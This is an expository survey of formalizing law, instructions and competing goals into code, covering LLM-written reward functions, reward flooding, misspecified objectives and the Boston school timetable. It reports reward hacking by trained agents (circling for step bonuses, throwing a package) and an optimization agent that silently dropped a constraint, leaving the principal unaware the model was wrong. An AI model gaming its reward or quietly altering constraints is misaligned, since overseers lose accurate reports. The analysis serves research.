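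The court's order declared the calculation method irrational and unlawful for these claimants (quoted in a later case, Upper Tribunal, 2023). In October 2020, the government introduced regulations that let it move a wage payment to a different assessment period (minister's answer, Parallel Parliament). When an opposition politician asked about compensation that December, the government described how the new rules would work in future cases (StreetGuide, *Universal Credit*, 2020).

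### Putting a lawyer on the team

An obvious remedy for misreadings is to have lawyers and programmers write the code together. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Code-ifying the Law*. They had 15 teams turn an excerpt from the American bankruptcy statute into a program that would ask users about their circumstances and tell them how the law applied. Five teams had one computer scientist, four had two, and six had a computer scientist and a law student in the later years of the degree.

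Most of the programs, including those from teams with a law student, gave incorrect legal advice and made the law look stricter than it is. The participants did not notice their errors, and the computer scientists were especially confident that their programs would be useful. Escher and colleagues conclude from recordings of the teams at work that the computer scientists looked for a closed set of rules, while the law students were used to reading a rule in light of its purpose and circumstances. The teams had no good way to combine these approaches.

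A benefits agency could do better than these teams because it can employ specialists instead of students, give them months instead of hours, and have others test the result. Six mixed teams are also too few to rule out that a lawyer helps somewhat. But the study weakens the common advice to simply put a lawyer on the team. Its participants lacked a shared way to check each other's work, and a lawyer who cannot read the code has to rely on the programmer's description of it.

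The programs' harshness matters in practice because someone wrongly classed as ineligible for bankruptcy relief may never apply, so no court or official will see the mistake. If a program wrongly classed someone as eligible, the error would probably come to light when their application failed.

### Language models as programmers

Language models can write code from a policy manual within minutes, so agencies have a strong reason to use them. Researchers at Georgetown University's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute tested this on food stamp and Medicaid rules from several American states and published the results in the Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025). The tests of summaries, rule extraction and code all used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

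When the researchers gave the model official documents and asked about eligibility, its answers were mostly accurate but incomplete. Two reviewers, who were not experts in the states' policies, scored the answers from 1 to 5. Those on food stamps in Georgia averaged 4.26 for accuracy and 1.74 for completeness. A programmer working from such answers would probably miss exceptions. One of the worst answers listed an age of 53 to 59 among the Georgia criteria, which would exclude nearly everyone if written into code. The answer had apparently presented a work rule for one group as a general condition.

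The model did better when it had to fill in a fixed list of rules. Without documents, it got every income and asset limit wrong in the three states tested. When a search system supplied relevant passages from the manuals, the model filled in nearly everything correctly. One of the few errors was about how long an approval lasts in Georgia, which the model answered even though the documents did not contain that information.

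In the final experiment, the researchers had the model turn a policy into working code. They gave it a passage containing everything it needed to decide whether someone in Georgia had to register for work to receive food stamps, and compared three ways of asking for the program.

| Instructions | Results of the program | Did it run? |
|---|---|---|
| A short request | Incorrect | Yes, but unreliably |
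| Detailed instructions in eight steps | Partly correct | Yes |
| A summary first, then an outline of the logic, then code | Incorrect | No |

The third method resembles the French procedure because the model wrote the code from its own outline, not from the policy. It could not recover details that the outline left out, which may be one reason for the poor result.

This was one task in one state, and the researchers had no test cases written by policy experts. Today's models program much better than GPT-4o, so they would probably write code that runs and make fewer logic errors. Better programming helps less when the manual is out of date, the relevant passage is missing, or the policy never settled a question such as how to round a month.

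In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues cite a state agency that claims its AI system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If the system learned the rules from past decisions, it may also have learned any mistakes that officials and earlier programs had made, and those mistakes would not appear in written rules that a lawyer could read.

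## Reward functions that language models write from instructions

A learning agent tries many behaviours and keeps the ones that score well, so a mistake in its reward function changes what it learns to do. Engineers have usually written these functions by hand. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were not as good as they could be. Language models can now write a first version of a reward function from a single sentence.

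### From an instruction to a trained robot

Two systems from 2023, Eureka and *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), set the pattern for writing reward functions from instructions. Both give GPT-4 an instruction, such as to pick up a cube and lift it by 0.2 metres, and a description of a simulated environment. For Text2Reward, experts write this description as a short Python outline that lists the robot, the objects and the quantities that code can read, such as positions and speeds. Eureka uses the simulator's source code, excluding any existing reward function.

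The language model returns a function that turns the simulation's state into a score. Text2Reward then runs the function and sends any error message back to the language model. This step cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero, but it doesn't detect functions that run without errors and reward the wrong thing.

An agent then trains on the score. A score of 1 for a lifted cube and 0 for anything else would match the aim exactly, but an agent that starts with random movements might never lift the cube, and so would have nothing to learn from. The generated code therefore also rewards progress. One published function for this task gives points for moving the gripper towards the cube, grasping it and bringing it close to the target height.

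The user asked for none of these extra terms, and each could introduce a mistake. The same function adds 0.1 points for every metre above the target height, although the user wanted 0.2 metres and no more. This does no harm, because another term subtracts 0.4 points for every metre of distance from the target. If the two weights were swapped, the robot would earn more the higher it lifted the cube.

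After an agent trains on the reward function, the language model gets feedback and revises the code. In Text2Reward, a person watches videos of the trained robot and comments in ordinary words. Eureka instead uses scores from a fitness function that comes with the benchmark. In each round, GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions and an agent trains on each. The one with the best score goes into the next round, along with a record of how its terms changed during training. With five rounds in each of five runs, Eureka tries 400 reward functions per task.

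Both systems did well by the measures their developers used. Eureka's rewards beat expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, and Text2Reward's matched or beat them on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.

Later systems have mostly kept the loop and changed the feedback. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) describe several that add images to Eureka's numerical feedback, for instance to discard unsafe candidates. Their own system uses images to explain what went wrong. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) diagnose one function at a time instead of searching through hundreds.

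### A chair that has to stay standing

In the opening diagram of *Text2Reward*, a user gives the goal "push the chair to the marked position" and later adds a condition the goal left out, "keep the chair standing". The code in the diagram measures how far the chair tilts. The robot can earn points for its progress while the tilt is below 36 degrees, and gets a penalty of 5 beyond that.

People who ask a colleague to push a chair across a room don't usually say that it should stay upright. But the original goal specifies only a position, so a chair lying on its side in the right place satisfies it. The user can't tell this from the training score and has to see the chair fall. Correcting the goal also requires a tilt limit, which the user never mentioned. With a limit of 36 degrees, a chair leaning at 30 degrees still counts as standing.

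The diagram is only an illustration. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the instruction already included preventing the chair from falling over, so somebody had thought of that condition in advance.

They did test such feedback on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Told to lie down, the robot lay the wrong way up. After a comment that its torso should be "top down, not bottom up", the language model wrote new code that produced the right posture. The researchers had also judged 98 of 100 attempts successful when the code was written without feedback. It is unclear whether any of those robots were upside down, but the instruction would have allowed it.

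The researchers gave the feedback themselves, playing users who saw videos and learning curves but no code. Such feedback depends on what the videos show. If the chair stays up in every video, nobody will think to require it, and a heavier chair, or one on a rougher floor, may later fall. Each correction also requires retraining, which took up to ten hours for some tasks.

### Hard to learn from or aimed at the wrong thing

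Xie and colleagues also used feedback on a robot that had to stack cubes. In this case, everyone agreed on what stacking meant, but the early reward code failed to guide the robot to do it. When the first draft drew on an expert's example from another task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100%. Drafts written without an example improved less.

Papers often count it as a failure of reward design both when a reward is hard to learn from and when it expresses the wrong aim. To tell these problems apart, one can ask what an agent would do if it maximized the reward perfectly. If the stakeholder would be happy with that behaviour but the agent never finds it, the reward is hard to learn from, and a better learning method may help. If the stakeholder would object to the behaviour, the reward expresses the wrong aim, and a better learning method may make the result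 worse.

Both problems occurred in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The experiments mainly used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent may have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. In one of these, DoorKey-8×8, an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal succeeded in 2.3% of attempts. That reward had the right aim but was hard to learn from. One reward function that a language model wrote for the same task added 0.02 points for every step forward. With it, the agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded in about 5% of attempts.

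The agent moves in circles because circling earns more than reaching the goal. Each forward step earns 0.02 points. Suppose that reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the attempt. An agent that gets there in 30 forward steps earns 1 + 30 × 0.02 = 1.6 points, while one that takes 400 forward steps in circles earns 400 × 0.02 = 8. The circling agent has learned to earn a high reward, so the error is in the reward function.

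A bonus that the agent can collect only once, such as 0.2 points for picking up the key, avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues relate such bonuses to a 1999 result by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. Let Φ(*s*) measure how far the agent has got in state *s*, and let γ be the factor by which it discounts a reward that comes one step later. For each move from *s* to *s*′, the agent receives an extra reward of

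*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

The agent loses as much by leaving a state as it gained by reaching it, apart from the discount, so it cannot gain extra reward by going in circles. Ng and colleagues proved that adding rewards of this form doesn't change which behaviour is best. Language models don't use this formula to construct their bonuses, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, but one-time bonuses come close to fitting the formula.

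Wang and colleagues examined 49 generated functions that their procedure had sent for revision. They attributed the problems in 23 to reward flooding, their term for repeated bonuses like the one for forward steps, and in 17 to misunderstandings of the environment, such as using the wrong number for an action. Only one had bonuses too small to help. A misunderstanding can lead to too little reward or too much. The agent may never receive a bonus tied to a data field that doesn't exist, and a bonus tied to the wrong action encourages that action. The sample contains only functions already under revision, so it doesn't show how often language models make these errors.

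Their repair procedure trains an agent for 500 attempts and compares its average reward with its success rate. A high reward with little success suggests flooding, while a low reward with little success suggests that the bonuses are too small. The language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, receives these numbers with a warning and can revise the reward function up to three times before the full training run of 3,000 attempts. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

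| Task | No added reward | First draft | After revision | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revision helped a great deal on the first two tasks, although the KeyCorridor results varied widely between runs. In FourRooms, every added reward, including the human-written one, made the agent perform worse.

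First drafts with the same total number of attempts reached only 57.9% on DoorKey-8×8 and 54.8% on KeyCorridor, so longer training does not explain the gains. The warnings may not explain much of them either. When the language model received only the numbers, success fell to 68.6% and 11.5%. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes, still without warnings about the particular function, brought it back up to 87.6% and 70.7%. Writing three functions and keeping the best gave 92.3% and 60.1%. With ten runs each, neither of these simpler methods was clearly worse than the full procedure.

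A wrong diagnosis can also damage a good reward. Wang and colleagues tried the procedure on simulated robots that run or hop, a task with no fixed point at which the robot has succeeded. The recorded success rate was always zero while the average reward was high, so the procedure diagnosed flooding every time, and the language model removed useful terms from its reward functions.

### Who decides what counts as success

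In MiniGrid, it is easy to tell whether an agent has reached the goal square. Most requests are less clear-cut, so the success measure is somebody's interpretation of the request. Eureka keeps the reward function that scores best on its fitness function, so its search does not select for anything the fitness function leaves out.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this measure may not fully match what people want. They had a person coach a simulated humanoid runner through written comments, then showed 20 people videos of this runner and the one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the coached runner, although it was slower.

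Scores can also hide a change of task. One of Text2Reward's functions for opening a cabinet door left out the final stage of the experts' reward, which was to steady the door. The agent learned faster with this function than with the experts', and this counted in Text2Reward's favour. But it was an improvement only if the user doesn't mind the door being left swinging.

Lee and colleagues set out to measure both how a robot does a task and whether it finishes. Their Reward Design Agent uses GPT-5 to split an instruction into subtasks and write reward functions for them. After training, GPT-5 uses images of the robot's attempts to score each subtask, explains what went wrong, and revises the subtasks and the code. The comparison system also used GPT-5 but followed Eureka's procedure.

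| Tasks | Measure | Reward Design Agent | Eureka's procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | Success | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Success | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Alignment | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Success means passing the benchmark's own test, such as getting a package to its destination. Alignment is how well videos of the robot match the instruction, as rated by another model, GPT-4.1, and rescaled from 0 to 1. On the humanoid tasks, reward functions written by people had a success rate below 0.1.

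Eureka's procedure succeeded more often on the humanoid tasks but followed the instructions less closely. One instruction was to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to the goal. The humanoid instead threw the package to the goal, which the benchmark counted as a success. Both systems used GPT-5, so the difference does not come from one having a better language model. In a separate test on two tasks, adding image analysis raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82.

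The alignment score is partly circular. The humanoid benchmark has no written instructions, so the researchers wrote them. GPT-5 then revised the rewards until the behaviour fitted its interpretation of those instructions, and GPT-4.1 graded the behaviour by its own interpretation. A misunderstanding shared by both models would not lower the score. The comparison also favours the Reward Design Agent because it worked towards a similar kind of judgement during training.

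The package task may be an example. The instruction doesn't mention hands, but GPT-5's list of subtasks required both hands on the back of the box. In one round, the humanoid pushed the box to the goal by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 marked this down and changed the code so that moving the box forward earned no reward unless both hands touched it.

Lee and colleagues consider leaning a violation of the instruction. Somebody who only wanted the package to arrive undamaged might accept leaning, and the new reward function would then be too strict. That depends on what the person who wanted the package delivered would accept, so better ratings can't settle it.

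The success rate doesn't provide an independent check either. The prompt for writing the reward code includes the benchmark's success test and an instruction to add a large bonus for passing it. A high success rate is good evidence that the agent learned to pass the test, but not that the test matches what anyone wanted.

### How training enlarges a small error

An error that looks minor in the code can have a large effect on behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can pass through a useful intermediate state on its way to a final goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points, but the agent must then wait 10,000 steps before trying again, so it averages about 0.01 points per step. If the reward function also mistakenly gives 5 points, a twentieth of the reward for the goal, for every step spent in the intermediate state, the agent does best by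 staying there forever and never pursuing the goal.

Leaving something out can have a similar effect. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of them. Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue *A*, quality of engagement *B*, diversity of content *C* and the well-being of the community *D*, and the total value is *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*. Because users' attention and space on the page are limited,

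*A*² + *B*² + *C*² + *D*² ≤ 100

The designers tell the machine to maximize only *A* + *B*. Revenue is easy to measure, quality of engagement and diversity are both costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The table shows one way the optimization could go, using invented starting values.

| Stage | *A* and *B*, each | *C* and *D*, each | Objective *A* + *B* | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
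| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The incomplete objective works well at first, and a designer who checked at the balanced stage would find everything going to plan. After that, the objective keeps rising while the total value falls. The last step adds only 0.14 to the objective but subtracts 1.86 from the total value, because the machine makes any change that raises the objective even slightly, no matter how much diversity and well-being is lost.

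Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more general result under several conditions. The person always prefers more of each attribute, and raising one always uses up resources available for the others. The machine's objective stays fixed, increases with every attribute it includes, and gets as close as possible to its highest attainable value. For any level of total value, the attainable states at or above that level must also form a compact set. Roughly, this means gains in some attributes can't keep making up for ever larger losses in others.

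Under these conditions, the machine will eventually push the total value arbitrarily low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without the condition about compact sets, the omission could do no harm. For example, if the limit were *A* + *D* ≤ 10 and the total value were *A* + *D*, each extra point of revenue would lower well-being by exactly one point, and the total could stay at 10 however far the machine went.

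Real tasks can break the other conditions too. A fallen chair may be harder to push than an upright one, so a robot might keep it standing even if its reward depends only on position. A weak learner may stop near the balanced stage. The theorem also doesn't cover how long the decline takes, so it can't show whether a particular robot will get that far during training.

The theorem assumes that nobody changes the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, at least in theory, a person who updates the objective at regular intervals can gain from the machine's work. This supports the feedback step in Text2Reward, as long as the person notices which attribute is falling.

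Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the concern to very capable agents with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. They acknowledge that most known cases of agents exploiting a faulty reward have been benign and that designers can typically fix the objective. In their model, random behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from an agent that knows its environment well enough to find extreme strategies. Writing an objective that rules out these strategies would take an impractical amount of information about what the designer wants, but limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives good results.

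The robots and grid-world agents described here are far from that capable, but the same reasoning applies on a smaller scale when an engineer reuses a reward function with a stronger learning method. If the old agent kept the chair upright only because it never found the quicker option of tipping it over, its good record is weak evidence of how the new agent will behave.

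## Competing goals turned into weights

If a formula contains more than one goal, someone has to decide what happens when the goals conflict. A designer who adds community well-being to a website's objective must still decide how much advertising revenue to give up for it. Stakeholders usually leave this open and ask the analyst to "balance" their goals. The analyst can formalize that as a weighted sum, a ranked list or a minimum level for each goal, and the choice of method can matter more than the numbers used in it.

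### Three bus plans

A weighted sum multiplies the score on each goal by a weight and adds up the results. This assumes a constant rate of exchange between goals. With weights of 2 and 1, one more point on the first goal always makes up for two points lost on the second, however little of the second is left. A ranked list compares plans on the first goal and uses the second only to break ties, so it assumes that the smallest gain on the first goal outweighs any loss on the second. Minimum levels exclude every plan that falls short on any goal, which assumes that nothing can make up for a shortfall, and they don't distinguish between the plans that pass.

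Suppose a council wants to balance speed and coverage in a new bus network. It has three plans, which score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) for speed and coverage. If speed has weight *w* and coverage has weight 1 − *w*, the plans' totals are 10*w*, 4 and 10(1 − *w*).

| Weight on speed | Fast plan (10, 0) | Compromise (4, 4) | Wide plan (0, 10) | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Wide |
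| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | Fast or wide |
| 0.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | Fast |

One of the two weights is always at least 0.5, so one of the extreme plans always scores at least 5 and beats the compromise. An analyst who adjusts the weights to find a middle way will see the answer jump from one extreme to the other, and may tell the council that no compromise exists. Ranking the goals also selects an extreme plan. Requiring a score of at least 3 on each goal leaves only the compromise.

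Weights can select some compromises. If the middle plan scored (6, 6), any weight on speed between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. Rejecting (4, 4) may also be reasonable. If the council could run the fast plan for half the year and the wide plan for the other half, the average would be (5, 5), which is better on both goals. But the higher average would do little for people whose streets had no bus for six months.

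Minimum levels also have drawbacks. A minimum of 3 would allow a plan that scores (3, 3) but rule out one that scores (2.9, 10), and a minimum of 5 would rule out all three of the council's plans.

The effect of a weight also depends on the units of measurement, so "twice the weight" has no definite meaning until someone chooses them. In an example from *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026), a school principal wants new start times that spread students across the morning and stay close to the current times, with twice the weight on the first goal. If the model counts students at the busiest start time and measures the average change in minutes, then with weights of 2 and 1 it will accept up to two more minutes of average change to move one student out of the busiest slot. If it counts students in hundreds, it will accept those two minutes only if at least a hundred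 students leave that slot.

### Boston's school start times

Boston's attempt to change its school start times in 2017 shows how hard it can be to balance competing goals. A school bus can serve several schools in one morning if they start at different times, so staggering start times saves a district money. But some schools then start very early and others finish late.

Boston Public Schools wanted high schools to start later, because research links later starts to better health and academic results. It also wanted elementary schools to finish by 4 p.m., and it promised to put any savings on buses back into the schools. A survey found parents with opposing preferences within every school, according to Boston.com's *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017).

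Dimitris Bertsimas, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and two doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, had won the district's competition for a better way to plan its buses. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that their routing program cut the fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017. They then built a model to choose school start times. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) explains that this requires an estimate of how each school's start time affects transport costs, and a way to reconcile those costs with other goals. They argue that districts' usual ad hoc methods can be expensive, unfair and even bad for students' health.

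The School Committee approved the new policy on 6 December 2017, and parents saw the list of times the following evening. The new timetable changed the start time of 84% of the city's 125 schools. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) describes a three-year-old whose school would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30. Many families faced a start two hours earlier, according to Metro, and worried about their jobs and the cost of after-school care. After two weeks of protests, Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the timetable on 22 December.

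One explanation for the failure is that the plan gave too little weight to changes in school times. The district's stated aims covered when schools should start and finish and what the buses should cost, but not how far a school should move from its existing time. A model with only those aims gives the same score to leaving one school at a good time and moving another by two hours to an equally good one, even though the move disrupts families who have arranged jobs and childcare around the old time. However, a penalty for change would also protect the existing timetable, including any unfair advantages in it.

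Unequal political voice may also have played a part. Families have more reason to protest against losing a convenient time than to turn up in support of gaining one. If the families with good times also have more influence, protests can preserve an unfair timetable. Metro reports that the backlash came mainly from parents of elementary school children, who stood to lose most. But the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, said that the changes would disproportionately harm families of colour, and the parents' group QUEST published a similar complaint. The opposition therefore wasn't simply privileged families defending what they had.

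Others blamed the consultation. The district said it had spent 18 months on outreach and held 17 meetings, but parents called the effort underwhelming, according to Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018). The order of events supports the parents, since people can discuss later starts for teenagers for 18 months without learning that their own child's school will open at 7:15. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) also treats the failure as political. A *Boston Globe* opinion piece, which QUEST recommended to parents, argued that the algorithm had only done what officials asked.

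The modellers have given somewhat different accounts. When the three became finalists for the 2019 Franz Edelman Award, an operations research prize, Bertsimas said, "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture", according to the education news site K-12 Dive. Martin said in MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools* that the team had talked to parents and district staff but focused on the transport system and its connection with start times. By 2026, *Let's Have a Conversation*, which Martin co-wrote, attributed the failure to stakeholders' feeling that the process excluded them.

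The timetable never came into force, and Boston didn't test a version with smaller changes or one that families had seen in draft, so it is impossible to tell how much each cause contributed. The last explanation shaped what the modellers tried next. In San Francisco, Delarue and Martin worked with a colleague on interactive spreadsheets that let principals, parents and administrators explore possible timetables. The people involved settled on a schedule, which is encouraging. But UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, notes that a 2019 California law barred middle schools from starting before 8:00 and high schools before 8:30. Nobody in the city could trade those limits away, and schools that had started earlier couldn't keep their old times, whereas Boston's protesters could ask for their old timetable back.

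### Which mothers receive a call

Changing a weight in a school timetable moves schools to different times. In a programme with a fixed number of places or phone calls, raising the weight of one group takes help away from another.

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and health workers can phone only some of them each week to encourage them. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta et al., 2026) describes how a program chooses whom to call. A mother counts as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The program estimates how likely each mother is to be engaged the following week, with and without a call. It assigns a reward of 1 for each engaged mother each week and selects the mothers for whom a call should add the most reward over time. Mothers who would listen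 anyway therefore rank low, as do those whom a call wouldn't persuade. Researchers call this type of model a restless multi-armed bandit, "restless" because people's engagement changes even when nobody phones them.

The method worked well by its own measure. In a seven-week study of 23,003 mothers, it reduced the cumulative drop in engagement by 32% compared with making no calls. Calling mothers in rotation reduced the drop by only 5%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

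A reward of 1 for everyone treats all mothers as equally important, but health workers sometimes want to favour a particular group. In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model, Gemini Pro, rewrite the reward to follow commands, such as one to "slightly focus on the oldest" while still prioritizing everyone. They used the same loop of drafting, training and revising as the robot systems. For each draft, they showed Gemini Pro how total engagement was split across age, education and income groups, and it picked the draft whose split best fitted the command.

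The word "slightly" has to become a number. The researchers' reference formula for this command gives 2.1 for an engaged mother in the oldest group and 0.1 for any other. One formula that Gemini Pro wrote gives 1.2 and 1. An invented case that looks only one week ahead shows the difference. A call would raise a younger mother's chance of being engaged from 0.3 to 0.5, and an older mother's from 0.6 to 0.7.

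| Reward (younger, older) | Gain from calling the younger mother | Gain from calling the older mother | Who gets the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (1, 1) | 0.20 | 0.10 | Younger |
| Gemini Pro's formula (1, 1.2) | 0.20 | 0.12 | Younger |
| Reference formula (0.1, 2.1) | 0.02 | 0.21 | Older |

Gemini Pro's formula is arguably closer to the ordinary meaning of "slightly", since the reference gives an older mother's engagement 21 times the weight of a younger one's. In the reference, "the oldest" also means women aged 51 to 60, who must be rare in a programme for new mothers.

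Behari and colleagues tested 16 commands in simulations that used data from 7,668 mothers. They scored the results on a scale from 0, for calling mothers at random, to 1, for training on the reference formula. The default reward averaged 0.57, Gemini Pro's first drafts 0.85 and its revised versions 0.92. These scores measure agreement with the reference formulas, and all 16 formulas apply the same 21-fold preference to commands that ask for a slight one. A sample prompt for Gemini Pro also included an example with the same weights. The results are good evidence that a command can redirect calls towards a group, but they don't show that the preference is as strong or as weak as a health worker would want.

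Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) found in *Balancing Act* that when Behari and colleagues' method followed a command to prioritize mothers with low incomes, engagement fell among highly educated mothers, whom the command didn't mention. Commands to prioritize two groups sometimes produced a reward that strongly favoured one of them or harmed one, although another draft of the reward would have been better for both.

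Their remedy takes the final choice away from the language model. Gemini Pro writes 20 candidate rewards, and a simulation scores each one separately on every part of the request. A rule chosen by the user then picks the candidate with the highest sum, product or minimum of these scores. In the bus example, the sum would select an extreme plan (10 against 8), while the product (16 against 0) and the minimum (4 against 0) would select the compromise. The user no longer has to set weights, but still has to decide whether a large gain for one group can make up for a small gain for another.

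A user can also ask for as little change as possible in how engagement is spread across features the request doesn't mention. The table shows results from simulations with 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week.

| Who picks the reward | Request | Summed change in engagement for prioritized groups | Unintended shift elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | Priorities only | +6.8% | 0.30 |
| Gemini Pro | Priorities and no side effects | −0.3% | 0.28 |
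| Scores and a fixed rule | Priorities only | +13.1% | 0.32 |
| Scores and a fixed rule | Priorities and no side effects | +15.4% | 0.10 |

When Gemini Pro made the choice, asking it to avoid side effects eliminated the benefit to the prioritized groups and barely reduced the side effects. When the simulation scored side effects explicitly, they fell by about two-thirds without reducing the benefit to those groups. The size of these effects is uncertain because health workers had made too few calls to measure the calls' impact reliably, and the researchers generated that part of the data artificially.

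A later paper, *VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025), keeps the original reward and has a language model write a bonus for the stated preference. After each round, the language model reads how overall engagement and the coverage of the favoured group have changed, and adjusts the bonus. The size of the bonus acts as a weight, so the language model is setting a weight, although Xiong and Tambe present the method as a way to avoid setting weights. They also rely on a theorem that for every efficient plan, there is some weight that selects it. A plan is efficient if no other plan does better on one goal without doing worse on another. The theorem doesn't hold for a fixed list of options. The (4, 4) bus plan, for example, is efficient, but no weight selects it.

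Another approach is to offer decision-makers several policies. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) used the method from *Balancing Act* to produce 200 reward functions, trained a policy on each, and looked for small portfolios that cover different views of how to weigh people's interests. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) instead trained a language model on people's choices between pairs of reward functions. The paper warns that goals such as "prioritize older individuals" are ambiguous and that public health datasets are often small, so the language model may learn the wrong preference.

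A trade-off isn't neutral just because a language model makes it without a formula. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), language models handed out work to a simulated community. Limiting the length of their output pushed them further towards efficiency, while simple threats or temptations in the prompt made them share the work more equally.

ARMMAN's own system ran from April 2022 and reached more than 350,000 mothers. The reward in *Decisions and Deployment* is still 1 for every engaged mother, whoever she is. Behari and colleagues stress that their version ran only in simulation, and they expect health experts to check how calls affect each group before anyone uses it.

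### Refining a schedule in conversation

Boston's parents found out what they objected to when they saw the timetable. Drossman and colleagues tested whether people can reach a better schedule by reacting to one proposal after another. They used a small version of the San Francisco problem with ten schools, 5,857 students and three start times, so there were 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible schedules.

The stakeholders were language models playing principals, parents, administrators and transport coordinators. Each had three goals, weighted by importance. One concerned a single school's start time, and the others were to keep the number of students at the busiest time below one limit and the average change below another. The researchers combined 109 such sets of preferences with two ways of talking, vague or precise, and two kinds of feedback, which made 436 stakeholders. Half of them could tell only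 whether a schedule was the best possible for them, and the other half could see which of their goals it met.

Another language model, the optimization agent, proposed schedules and changed the optimization model in response to comments. It could fix or forbid a school's start time, change the weights, limit the load or the average change, and remove limits it had set. GPT-4.1 filled both roles. The table shows how often the stakeholder's best possible schedule appeared.

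| Interaction | Vague stakeholders | Precise stakeholders | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message and one reply | 15.6% | 17.9% | 16.7% |
| The same, after being told to share everything | 19.3% | 33.5% | 26.3% |
| Full conversation | 56.9% | 73.4% | 65.1% |

The opening schedule was already the best possible for 8.3% of the stakeholders. Those who had been told to share everything still had a low success rate, which suggests that holding back information wasn't the main problem. Drossman and colleagues argue that stakeholders often mentioned a goal only after seeing a schedule that missed it. For example, someone might ask for a later start and object to the crowded time slot only when it appeared.

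Part of the gain came from stakeholders in conversations having several chances to find a good schedule. A conversation lasted 6.5 turns on average, and the researchers counted the best schedule that came up at any point. The stakeholders also had a tool that showed when they had reached the best possible schedule, which no real parent has. Even so, they failed to find it in about a third of the conversations.

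The agent's freedom to change the model also mattered. In one conversation, an agent that wrote its own code offered to leave some schools without a start time, to show how tight the schedule was. The simulated principal agreed, and the agent exempted a school from the rule that every school needs a start time. The code ran, and the principal couldn't have known the model was now wrong. An agent limited to the fixed set of changes could not make this error. When it tried to keep the principal's school at 9:30 and the average change below 16 minutes, it reported that no schedule met both conditions and asked which one to relax, whereas a weighted sum would have returned a schedule without revealing the conflict.

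An agent that wrote its own code and received no background on the problem, much like an ordinary chatbot, found the best schedule in only 31.4% of conversations. This rose to 44.7% with GPT-5 as the agent, while the agent with the fixed set of changes reached 63.3%. Better language models therefore narrow the gap, although the fixed changes would hinder anyone whose request didn't fit them.

The test probably makes compromises look easier to find than they are. The researchers generated the target schedules by varying the weights in a weighted sum, then wrote preferences to match. Each target could therefore be found with some set of weights, and none was a compromise like the (4, 4) bus plan.

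Each conversation also served only one stakeholder, so the 436 stakeholders could all end up with different schedules, while a district has to adopt a single one. Conversations like these might have shown Boston's families earlier what they would give up if high schools started later, but the district would still have had to decide whose objections should count more.

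## Which kinds of intent resist formalization

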